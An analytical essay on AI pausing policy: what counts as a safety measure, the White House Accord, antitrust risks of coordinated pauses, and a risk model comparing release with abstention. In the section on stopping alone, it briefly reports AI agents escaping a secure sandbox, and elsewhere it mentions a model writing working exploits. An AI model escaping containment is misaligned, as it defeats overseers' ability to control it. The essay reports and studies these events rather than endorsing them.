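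In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic supported laws like these. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless work and missed the real risks. Disclosure would let the public see the dangers as they emerged and help lawmakers target them later. By 2026, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

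### The White House Accord and the federal proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

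The companies agreed to four layers of controls. They will monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models "during training and deployment", especially for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outsider will check again, and a committee of independent board members will oversee the results.

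This is almost exactly what the looser version of the narrow definition covers. The accord applies to models in training as well as finished ones, but it is written on the assumption that companies will keep training them. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that the summit followed suggestions from technology executives that development should slow down. None of the four layers limits the speed of development or specifies when a company must stop. Companies must fix the problems they find, but each decides for itself whether that requires a halt.

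Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Later laws could still create a power to stop training, but the accord contains no promise of one.

Amodei's own proposals for federal law have expanded from restricting release to restricting training as well. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft. Independent testers would assess each model above a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then "block or deter deployment" if the risks were unacceptable. Under this proposal, an AI company could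 still train a model that it was not allowed to release, just as an aircraft maker can build a prototype that regulators would never let carry passengers. By November, as his five principles show, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training too.

A draft bill from Anthropic came between those two proposals. The company circulated it confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in a provision that Anthropic promised to reword. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main safety bill already before Congress.

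A tougher bill can still leave training uncovered. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy their most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, but it defines deployment as giving people outside the developer access to a system. A company could therefore train a model and use it internally without breaking that ban, though internal use is how an AI system would speed up the development of its successors.

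The table shows what each text can stop. "Release" includes withdrawing a model that is already available.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? | Can it restrict particular uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Yes, if mitigations cannot keep risk below the company's threshold | Yes, on the same condition | Only through each company's framework |
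| Coordinated pausing | Proposal | Yes, after a failed test, including at other developers | Yes | Yes, by restricting access |
| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | Replaced | Yes, without adequate safeguards | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Voluntary, in force | Yes, but promised only in two situations that depend on competitors | As for training | Yes, through filters and access controls |
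| EU AI Act | Law | No express power | Yes | Yes, through banned practices |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Yes, if the company finds the risks unacceptable | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Only if the company's framework contains such a promise | As for training | As for training |
| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
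| White House Accord | "Morally binding" | No | No | Controls on hacking and other dangerous behaviour |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft | Not clearly | Yes, if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Not its main concern |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | No | Yes, if the developer avoids testing | No |

Voluntary commitments restrict training more often than laws do. A company gives up much less by making a promise it can revise than by accepting a law that can stop its work, so this difference doesn't show that companies hold the wide definition and legislators the narrow one. Documents about AI safety regularly include decisions not to develop a model. Those that can stop training almost always do so only under certain conditions.

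### Conditional and unconditional stops

That pattern suggests a compromise between the two definitions, in which stopping counts as a safety measure only if it is conditional. A developer that stops because a model failed a test has examined the danger and can resume once it has fixed the problem. The condition gives the company a reason to improve its safeguards and lets everyone know what would count as success. Someone who wants to stop AI development regardless of test results is apparently not interested in making any system safer.

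One reply is that the two kinds of stop differ only in who must prove what before work continues. Suppose the agreed limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and the best evidence puts the risk from a planned model between 0.02 and 1 percent. This evidence doesn't show whether the risk is above or below the limit. The company can therefore go ahead if it has to stop only when somebody shows that the risk is above the limit, but it must wait if it first has to show that the risk is below it. Since the limit and the evidence are the same in both cases, it would be odd to call only one of these rules a safety measure.

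Many proposals that people describe as unconditional would allow work to go ahead given good enough evidence of safety. Examples include the Future of Life Institute's "prohibition" on superintelligence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's halt and the call not to create mirror bacteria. In each case, whoever wants to proceed must first provide that evidence, and the prohibition also requires strong public support.

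The existing texts also differ in who has to supply the evidence. In October 2024 Anthropic committed to showing that its models were far enough from a dangerous threshold. Its draft bill would instead require the government to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Aviation regulators require the manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. All three approaches are conditional, but they could lead to very different decisions about the same model.

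The reply doesn't cover every case. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, and a developer could not have ended it early by proving that its model was safe. No proof could end a permanent renunciation either. The condition for lifting a restriction can also be unrelated to safety. The Future of Life Institute's prohibition would still apply to a superintelligence that every expert considered safe if the public opposed it. Requiring public support protects people's right to decide, and on the wide definition it is a safety measure only to the extent that it is also meant to prevent harm.

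A condition can also concern something other than the system. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead, regardless of its test results. If a stop counts as a safety measure only because it responds to facts about a model, this promise fits the compromise poorly, although it is part of a safety policy and is plainly meant to reduce risk.

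In practice, a conditional rule can also have much the same effect as a moratorium. If Westover is right that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, then requiring developers to make one before training would, with honest auditors, halt the training of every such model until research improved. It would be strange if the rule's status as a safety measure depended on how quickly researchers learned to satisfy it.

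Conditions are still valuable. A clear threshold lets a company plan its work and lets outsiders check whether the company kept its word, and a conditional stop can end once it has done its job. These are good reasons to prefer conditional stops in many policies, but a stop doesn't need a condition to count as a safety measure. A town might close an icy bridge until the ice melts, then close it permanently because engineers find that the steel has rusted beyond repair. Only the first closure has a condition, but both protect drivers by keeping them off a dangerous bridge.

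## Agreements to slow down under competition law

Under coordinated pausing, a developer may have to stop because a rival's model failed a test. In the United States, companies that agreed to this could be sued under competition law, known there as antitrust law. A judge might then have to decide whether they were cooperating on safety or agreeing to give their customers less.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by giving good reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes agreements to limit output as the classic example, and includes limits on developing products as well as on making them.

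Suppose four rival AI companies agree on a common test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Each can still build as fast as it likes and try to pass the test before the others. If they agree instead that none of them will train a larger model before 2028, they stop competing to make the improvements their customers are paying for.

Some people who usually distrust agreements between rivals support testing standards. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, lists coordination on safety testing among the kinds of AI collaboration that often help competition. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) wants antitrust agencies to confirm that they will apply the rule of reason to safety-standards work that is open to all companies on equal terms. It also wants a general safe harbour for collaborators with a combined market share of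 up to 20 percent, but the leading AI developers together would almost certainly exceed that.

A test that takes 60 days can delay a release as much as an agreement to wait 60 days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that progress should be slower than it could be because "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). On this account, the slowdown is a by-product of safety work. Courts are usually more lenient with a restriction that companies need for a legitimate joint project than with one that stands alone, so a 60-day delay is easier to defend if the testers need that long.

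### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in a federal court in northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

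The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals agree to collective restraint instead of each being accountable for its own conduct. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. Both sides can say they are defending safety, since the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI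 will escape human control if profit-seeking companies settle safety rules by private agreement.

The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that to get past the opening stage of a case, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not merely that competitors acted alike. Three executives endorsed a rival's essay on the day it appeared, which is suggestive, but they did not all commit to the same thing. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had, while Hassabis called the direction correct but said parts of the plan needed another look. Neither statement is a promise to delay a particular model. By early December, news outlets had reported no ruling in the case.

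### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies will probably want to argue that it protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price for a project, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society said bidding would tempt engineers to offer low prices and do inferior work, which would endanger public safety. As Felstead recounts, the Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

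The Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding that it was insincere or that the danger was imaginary. The trial court had made no finding on how likely the danger was, and the justices didn't ask for one. In their view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so anyone who thinks an industry is an exception has to persuade Congress. If the society really meant to keep buildings from collapsing, its ban was a safety measure under the wide definition, but it was still unlawful.

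AI companies that defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes their products dangerous would make much the same argument. They could distinguish their case by pointing out that the bidding ban applied to simple and complex projects alike, whereas a pause could begin only after a model failed a test and cover only similar models. The Court also accepted that professional rules can promote competition. For example, if a common test gives hospitals enough confidence to buy a model, it improves the market for that model, and judges can consider this benefit under the rule of reason.

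Felstead suggests that frontier AI may be different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. A court might therefore be more tolerant of a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since a collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer. If judges can weigh only effects on competition, as one reading of the 1978 case implies, they can't consider the strongest moral reason for a pause, which is that it protects everyone.

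### A waiver for safety conversations

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing that the government need not take part in talks between the laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Huamani, Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

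They can both be right if they have different activities in mind. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Companies can probably compare testing methods without special permission, but discussing how long each will hold back its next model is much riskier.

How a waiver defines "safety measure" could matter a great deal. If Congress exempted agreements on "safety measures" without defining the term, companies could use the wide definition to protect a joint decision not to train a model. Plaintiffs would argue for the narrow definition, which covers only testing and safeguards.

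In an earlier article for Lawfare, a legal publication, Felstead also suggested that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The 2015 law that created this exemption specified what companies could share, and expressly did not permit them to exchange information about future competitive planning. A similar law for AI would let one laboratory warn another about a dangerous capability, but probably would not let it disclose when its next training run would begin.

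Officials have mostly been hostile to any exemption. Senator Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Speaking for himself, he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption along with regulations that would keep out new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption they sought as broad. Some senators had supported an exemption and tried to add one for AI to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

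Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* lists ways the leading companies could profit from a joint slowdown. It might delay stricter laws, expensive safety standards might keep out smaller competitors, and a pause would give the companies time to earn back what they have spent on existing models. An executive can want all this and also fear the next model. Under the wide definition, the slowdown would be a safety measure despite these mixed motives, but customers would lose just as much.

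### What the antitrust experts answered

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put a question to a panel of antitrust experts. If AI companies agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, should the law treat this as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection? According to the Chamber's *the prompt report* (2025), the panel includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations.

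The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the experts opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. Some recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Another expert thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. The report also includes a warning about the "long history" of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

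One expert disputed the idea that existing law already allows companies to suppress competition as far as safety requires, citing the engineers' case. The expert argued that agencies lack the expertise to weigh a loss of competition against other benefits, and that if they accepted safety as a justification, they might have to accept many other social and economic aims. The Chamber quotes individual answers but doesn't report how many experts held each view, so its survey is better evidence of the arguments experts make than of how many experts accept each one.

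Guidance would help with some kinds of cooperation more than others. The Justice Department and the FTC have withdrawn their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and are considering new ones. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposes broader protection for companies that exchange aggregated, anonymised or sufficiently old data. This might cover a shared database of test failures. But to verify a pause, each company needs current information about what a particular rival is training, and antitrust enforcers worry most about that kind of exchange.

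Guidance also can't prevent subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. To use hypothetical figures, if a court found that an illegal slowdown had made ten million subscriptions each worth $1 a month less for a year, the subscribers' losses would be $120 million and the companies would owe them $360 million. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation could deter companies even from agreements that a court would eventually uphold.

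### Stopping alone, in parallel, by agreement or by order

A company that decides on its own to stop has made no agreement with a rival, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. Two examples are Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining and OpenAI's decision in September, reported by Fortune, to pause training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure "sandbox". This is true whether people call the decision a safety measure, a way to save money or a mistake.

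Companies may also stop in parallel without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave its own reason, and independent decisions remain lawful even if the whole industry slows down as a result. If plaintiffs claimed that the companies had secretly coordinated, those reasons would matter as evidence. An escape from a sandbox gives a company grounds to stop whatever its rivals do, which makes a secret agreement less likely. The details of the escape would help the company in court, but the label "safety measure" would not strengthen its case.

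Some of what companies say about safety could be used against them. Felstead quotes an essay by Anthropic's research institute, which said the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one company would achieve little. If Anthropic later stopped at the same time as its rivals, plaintiffs could say that it must have had assurances from them, because by its own account it had little reason to stop alone. The subscribers could use the July statement about competitive pressure in the same way.

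The "safety measure" label might have some effect when companies agree to stop. If they promise one another to stop developing and releasing models, Felstead thinks a court might treat the promise as an output restriction and condemn it per se. An arrangement would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with an auditor, who would test the models and tell the companies when to pause. Even then, one company's failed test would limit what another could sell. The features that make a pause reliable, such as verification and consequences for leaving, would also help plaintiffs prove that an agreement existed.

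The companies might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason by presenting a joint pause as a safety measure. Their argument would be stronger if they showed that the pause is tied to test results, covers few models and ends when the danger has been dealt with. They would still have to identify a benefit for competition, and after the engineers' case, protecting the public is unlikely to be enough.

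If a statute orders the companies to stop, they are obeying the law rather than conspiring, so Felstead expects the antitrust problem largely to disappear. That would hold even if Congress ordered the halt to save electricity, so this protection does not depend on how "safety measure" is defined. Companies that joined a voluntary accord would have much weaker protection, even if officials encouraged it. The definition could still matter in a lawsuit about the government's powers. If a statute let an agency require "safety measures" from AI developers, the agency could use the wide definition to justify forbidding a training run, and the developer would have good reason to argue for the narrow one.

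## How each definition changes the evaluation of a proposal

Suppose an evaluator is judging a developer's plan to release a new model with safeguards, and her instructions tell her to compare the available safety measures. The definition of "safety measure" then determines which alternatives she considers and what baseline she compares the plan with. Under the narrow definition, the alternatives are different sets of safeguards for a model that the developer is going to build, and the natural baseline is the same model without safeguards. The wide definition adds the option of not building the model, so she can also compare the plan with a world in which this developer has no such model.

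### The "no action" alternative

U.S. federal agencies must make a similar comparison when they review a project's environmental effects. The National Environmental Policy Act (1970) requires an agency to write a detailed statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a mine. The statement covers the foreseeable effects, any irreversible use of federal resources, and a reasonable range of alternatives. In 2023 Congress specified that the analysis of a "no action" alternative includes any negative environmental impacts of not going ahead. So if a town would keep burning coal because an agency refused to approve a wind farm, the agency should include the smoke from that coal in its analysis.

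Listing "no action" as an alternative gives it no advantage over the others. The Supreme Court clarified in May 2025 that the National Environmental Policy Act is purely procedural, according to *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* (Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, 2025). So an agency can find that doing nothing would harm the environment least and still approve the project, as long as it has done the analysis.

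The Act covers federal actions, so an AI company doesn't have to write such a statement before a training run. But an evaluator could borrow the method by describing what is likely to happen if the developer doesn't build the model, including anything bad, and leaving the choice to whoever has the authority to make it. This would partly answer the worry that safety experts who list abstention are making a political decision.

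Even with a wide definition, the method lets an agency exclude alternatives by describing its purpose narrowly, because the Act requires alternatives to meet "the purpose and need of the proposal". A ferry may be an alternative if the purpose is to get people across the river, but not if it is to build a road bridge. Likewise, a developer that describes its purpose as releasing a frontier model excludes a small specialised model that could do the work its customers need.

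### An example with a rival

The figures in this example are invented. Releasing a model carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe without safeguards and a 4 percent risk with them. If the developer abstains, a rival builds a similar model with probability *q*, and that model carries an 8 percent risk. If the developer releases its model, the rival adds no risk.

Abstaining then carries a risk of 8 percent times *q*.

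| Option | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.75 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Release with safeguards | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Do not build | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Abstention carries less risk than a safeguarded release only when *q* is below one half. In general, *q* must be below the risk of the safeguarded model divided by the risk of the rival's. If better safeguards reduced the developer's risk to 2 percent, *q* would have to be below a quarter. If the rival were as careful as the developer, with a risk of 4 percent, abstention could never be the riskier choice. On risk alone, the case for release therefore depends on the rival being both likely to build and less careful than the developer.

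A narrow evaluation of the same plan reports that the safeguards reduce the risk by 60 percent, from 10 percent to 4. That figure is correct for every value of *q*. But compared with abstaining, releasing the model with safeguards doubles the risk when *q* is 0.25, from 2 percent to 4, and cuts it by a third when *q* is 0.75, from 6 percent to 4. Someone who reads only the 60 percent figure can't tell whether the developer is making the world safer or more dangerous.

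The narrow definition does include training the model and withholding it. In this example, the rival is as free to build as it would be if the developer never trained the model, and withholding adds the risks of theft and internal use. Training and withholding the model is therefore riskier than not training it, unless the withheld model helps with safety research or defence. When *q* is low, a narrow list can omit the safest option, not training the model, while including the second-safest, withholding it.

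A narrow evaluation is still useful when, for example, a government has already decided that the model should exist and an evaluator has been asked to compare two filters. Her report only needs to mention that the 60 percent is relative to an unprotected release, so that nobody takes it as a reason to build the model.

### Whether the rival would build anyway

The assumption that the rival adds no risk if the developer goes ahead is strong. It might hold if the rival gave up once the developer had won the customers, but AI companies more often respond to a competitor's model by releasing their own.

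Suppose instead that the rival builds with probability *p* even when the developer releases its model, and that the two models fail independently. The total risk of a safeguarded release is then 1 − 0.96 × (1 − 0.08*p*). If the rival is certain to build whatever the developer does, the risk is about 11.7 percent with both models and 8 percent with the rival's alone. "They will build it anyway" is therefore a reason to abstain here, because releasing would add a second danger to the first. The case for release depends on the claim that the developer's withdrawal would make the rival *more* likely to build. If *p* is 0.3, *q* has to be above about 0.79 before a safeguarded release carries less risk than abstention.

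The developer's best answer is that its presence makes the rival safer. It might publish safety research that the rival uses, set a standard that customers come to expect, or supply tools for defending against the rival's model. Anthropic gives a related reason for staying at the frontier, warning that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace. In the example where the rival is certain to build, the developer's presence would have to cut the rival's risk from 8 percent to below about 4.2 percent to offset the risk from the developer's own model. That is possible, but it is a large effect to assume without evidence.

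An American appeals court has considered a similar assumption about coal. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, approved four coal leases in Wyoming after an environmental review. The bureau had concluded that the leases made no appreciable difference to national carbon dioxide emissions, because the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere if it refused them, according to ELR's *Wildearth Guardians v. BLM* (2017). Environmental groups replied that it would be very difficult for other mines to replace so much coal. The court held that the reviews and the resulting decisions were arbitrary and capricious because they omitted data that mattered to the choice, according to Justia's *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017). E&E News' *Court spurns BLM’s ‘irrational’ approach to climate review* reports that the judge called the bureau's approach to emissions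 "irrational".

The bureau had listed "no action", as required, but made the option pointless by assuming that *q* was 1. An evaluator of AI could do the same and still call her analysis wide. The ruling doesn't show that *q* is low for AI. A frontier model is harder to replace than a load of coal, since few companies have the chips and staff to build one, but a developer that withdraws also frees chips, staff and customers for its rivals. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate displacement, the extent to which others do what the developer gives up, and defend that estimate.

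Some companies' safety policies already apply this reasoning to safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found "marginal risk" clauses in the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which let a company judge its precautions against its competitors'. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that the study assessed, the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, since the extra risk from its own model would be small. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends such flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

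Each company may be right that its own contribution is small while the total grows. Two developers may also each build only because they expect the other to, as in a stag hunt, and then *q* depends partly on the evaluations that use it. An evaluator can address this by estimating *q* twice, once for a developer that abstains alone and once for one that abstains under an agreement its rival has joined.

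### Benefits that people give up

The example counts only catastrophes and leaves out the model's benefits. People who want the model built can argue that this biases the comparison against building it. A model that helps find a treatment a year earlier saves people who will certainly be ill that year, whereas the 4 percent is a guess about an event nobody has seen. On this view, an evaluation that assigns abstention zero risk and considers nothing else would have kept almost every useful technology off the market.

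The objection is right that an evaluator has to count benefits. The evaluator can do this by asking how much risk of catastrophe people would accept in exchange for them. If that amount is *b* percentage points, a safeguarded release is worth *b* − 4. Abstention is worth *q* × (*b* − 8), because if the rival builds the model, people get its benefits along with its risk. If the benefits are worth 2 points, abstention is better only when *q* is below one third, compared with one half when benefits are left out. If they are worth 4 points or more, abstention is never better.

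These results assume that the rival's model is as useful as the developer's. They show that displacement applies to benefits as well as harm. Someone who argues that a pause is futile because a rival would build the same model can't also claim that patients would lose everything the model offers. If *q* is 0.9, patients lose only a tenth of the expected benefits. But the company may lose all its sales to the rival, so its estimate of what abstention gives up will usually overstate the public's loss.

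### Harms that AI could have prevented

A related objection is that the world would not be safe without the model either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them for as little as $50 a run. Attackers could use such a model, but so could the people who repair the software. The flaws existed before the model did, and if no AI had found them, a criminal or a foreign government might have found some of them first.

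Suppose the developer's model carries a 4 percent risk but would also remove a separate danger of one percentage point, and the rival's model would remove that danger too. Abstaining then leaves the danger in place if the rival doesn't build, so the total risk of abstaining is 8*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 7*q*, in percentage points. This is lower than the 4 percent risk of building only when *q* is below about 0.43.

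The comparison should include the dangers of not building the technology, as it does under the "no action" clause of the environmental law. These dangers are also a reason to list abstention as an option, since an evaluator who compares only safeguards can't show that abstention would leave hospitals open to attack. A developer that believes the world needs its model has as much to gain from including abstention as someone who wants the developer to stop.

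A developer has a motive to exaggerate the harm its product will prevent, so claims about prevented harm need the same evidence as claims about safeguards. If a narrower model, trained mainly to find and repair flaws, would remove the same danger at a lower risk, the protection would be a reason to build that model rather than the general one.

### A later rush to catch up

Abstention usually ends, and critics of pauses point out that chips and methods keep improving while developers wait. The pause would then replace several moderate risks with one large one. When it ends, a developer may skip the intermediate models from which researchers would have learned what goes wrong. Competitors would all start at once, and because each would fear losing the lead, they would have little patience for tests.

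This worry can be added to the example too. Suppose that if the rival doesn't build now, the developer returns in two years with a model whose risk is *L* percent. The total risk of abstaining is 8*q* + (1 − *q*)*L*, in percentage points:

- If two years of research have lowered *L* to 2, abstention carries less risk than release today when *q* is below one third.
- If nobody has learned anything and *L* is still 4, abstention is never safer.
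- If a rush has raised *L* to 6, abstention is riskier whatever the rival does.

The critics are therefore right that a temporary halt can increase the total risk. Carlsmith's example of two countries illustrates the same point, since restraint was worthwhile there because people used the time to learn. But people can partly choose how a halt ends. Developers could agree in advance to resume in small steps, with tests between them, and governments could limit the growth of computing power during the halt. A proposal that includes such a plan deserves a lower *L* than one that only names a starting date. Not pausing has a similar problem, since a company that is already racing also takes steps faster than it can study them.

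### Measuring harm that never happened

An evaluator can test a filter by sending it 1,000 dangerous requests and counting how many get through, but she can't run a test like this on a model that doesn't exist. If a company claims that cancelling a training run saved a million lives, no test can prove it wrong, and the company can claim more credit by making the cancelled model sound more frightening. This is a serious objection to scoring abstention by the harm it prevents, and it probably explains much of why the narrow definition appeals to people who design tests.

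The difference is smaller for catastrophes than for ordinary failures, because nobody observes a prevented catastrophe, whether a filter or abstention prevented it. The test measures how often the filter works under attack, but someone still has to estimate how many of the remaining failures would lead to disaster. The 10 percent and the 4 percent in the example are both such estimates. Even so, she can examine a model when she evaluates the filter and has only a forecast when she evaluates abstention, so her range for abstention should be wider.

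A wide range can still be informative. If the evidence puts *q* between 0.2 and 0.8, abstention carries a risk of 1.6 to 6.4 percent. The evaluator can't say whether that is better or worse than 4 percent, but she can tell the developer that the decision depends on what the rival would do, and that another month of testing filters won't settle it. She can also verify some facts about abstention itself, such as whether the training run took place, whether the chips went to other work, and whether the company wrote down beforehand what would make it stop.

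### How one study scores a promise to stop

Published ratings of AI companies have to solve this problem, and they do it mostly by scoring companies' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has a policy to "put development on hold" for as long as its precautions can't reach the level it has set for a given danger.

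To score well, a company has to commit to pausing "development and/or deployment" and describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use. Because of the "and/or", a company that promised only to delay a release could earn some credit without promising to stop developing the model.

No company scored above 50 percent on this criterion.

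| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| 25% | G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

Even the promises with the highest scores had gaps. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its critical threshold but did not promise to withdraw a model. Meta's promise applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other models already posed might not have counted. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

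A company with a perfect policy on stopping and nothing else would receive only 3.25 points out of 100. The criterion for stopping makes up 20 percent of a group of criteria, the group makes up 65 percent of one of the study's four dimensions, and each dimension is a quarter of the total (0.2 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325).

Based on the study's rounded scores, leaving out the pause policy criterion would change no company's overall score by much more than one point, but it would move Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Google DeepMind scores 10 percent on the pause policy and 30 percent on the group of criteria that includes it. The pause policy contributes 2 of those 30 points. The other 28 come from criteria with 80 percent of the group's weight, so without the pause policy the group score would be 28 ÷ 0.8, or 35 percent. That would raise Google DeepMind's overall score of 20 percent by about 0.8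 points, while Meta's 21 percent would fall by about 0.9 points.

The study therefore counts a promise to stop as part of managing risk, but its overall scores hardly depend on it. This low weight doesn't mean the researchers thought stopping unimportant, since a promise to stop takes effect only when other precautions fail, and a policy first needs many other things, including thresholds for judging when they have failed. Another criterion, worth about 1.6 percent of the total, covers whether a company has a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with development and release. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 percent on that criterion, and they did better on it than on promising to stop.

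Because the criterion has a low weight, a company's overall score changes little when it drops a promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that in April 2026 Meta changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical tier in a new version of its policy. If Meta's score on the criterion fell from 50 percent to zero as a result, its overall score would drop by about 1.6 points. A reader who followed only the overall score could easily miss that Meta no longer promised to stop.

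The researchers assessed companies' written policies, not their conduct. A company that cancelled a dangerous model without having written a policy would get no marks on this criterion, while one that wrote an excellent policy and never followed it could get full marks. The researchers acknowledge this gap between policy and practice for all their criteria, but it matters more for abstention, which consists of what a company does or doesn't do.

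### Whether the AI Safety Index rewards abstention

The Future of Life Institute publishes a broader rating twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades, which the institute converts to numbers and averages. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), and no company scored above a D+ in existential safety.

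None of the 37 indicators gives a company credit just for not building a model, but several give credit for statements about not building one. The indicator for existential safety strategy covers whether a company has clear criteria for halting development or deployment, and another records whether it has endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. When grading safety policies, the reviewers also considered companies' promises to stop. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises, and the institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind restore theirs.

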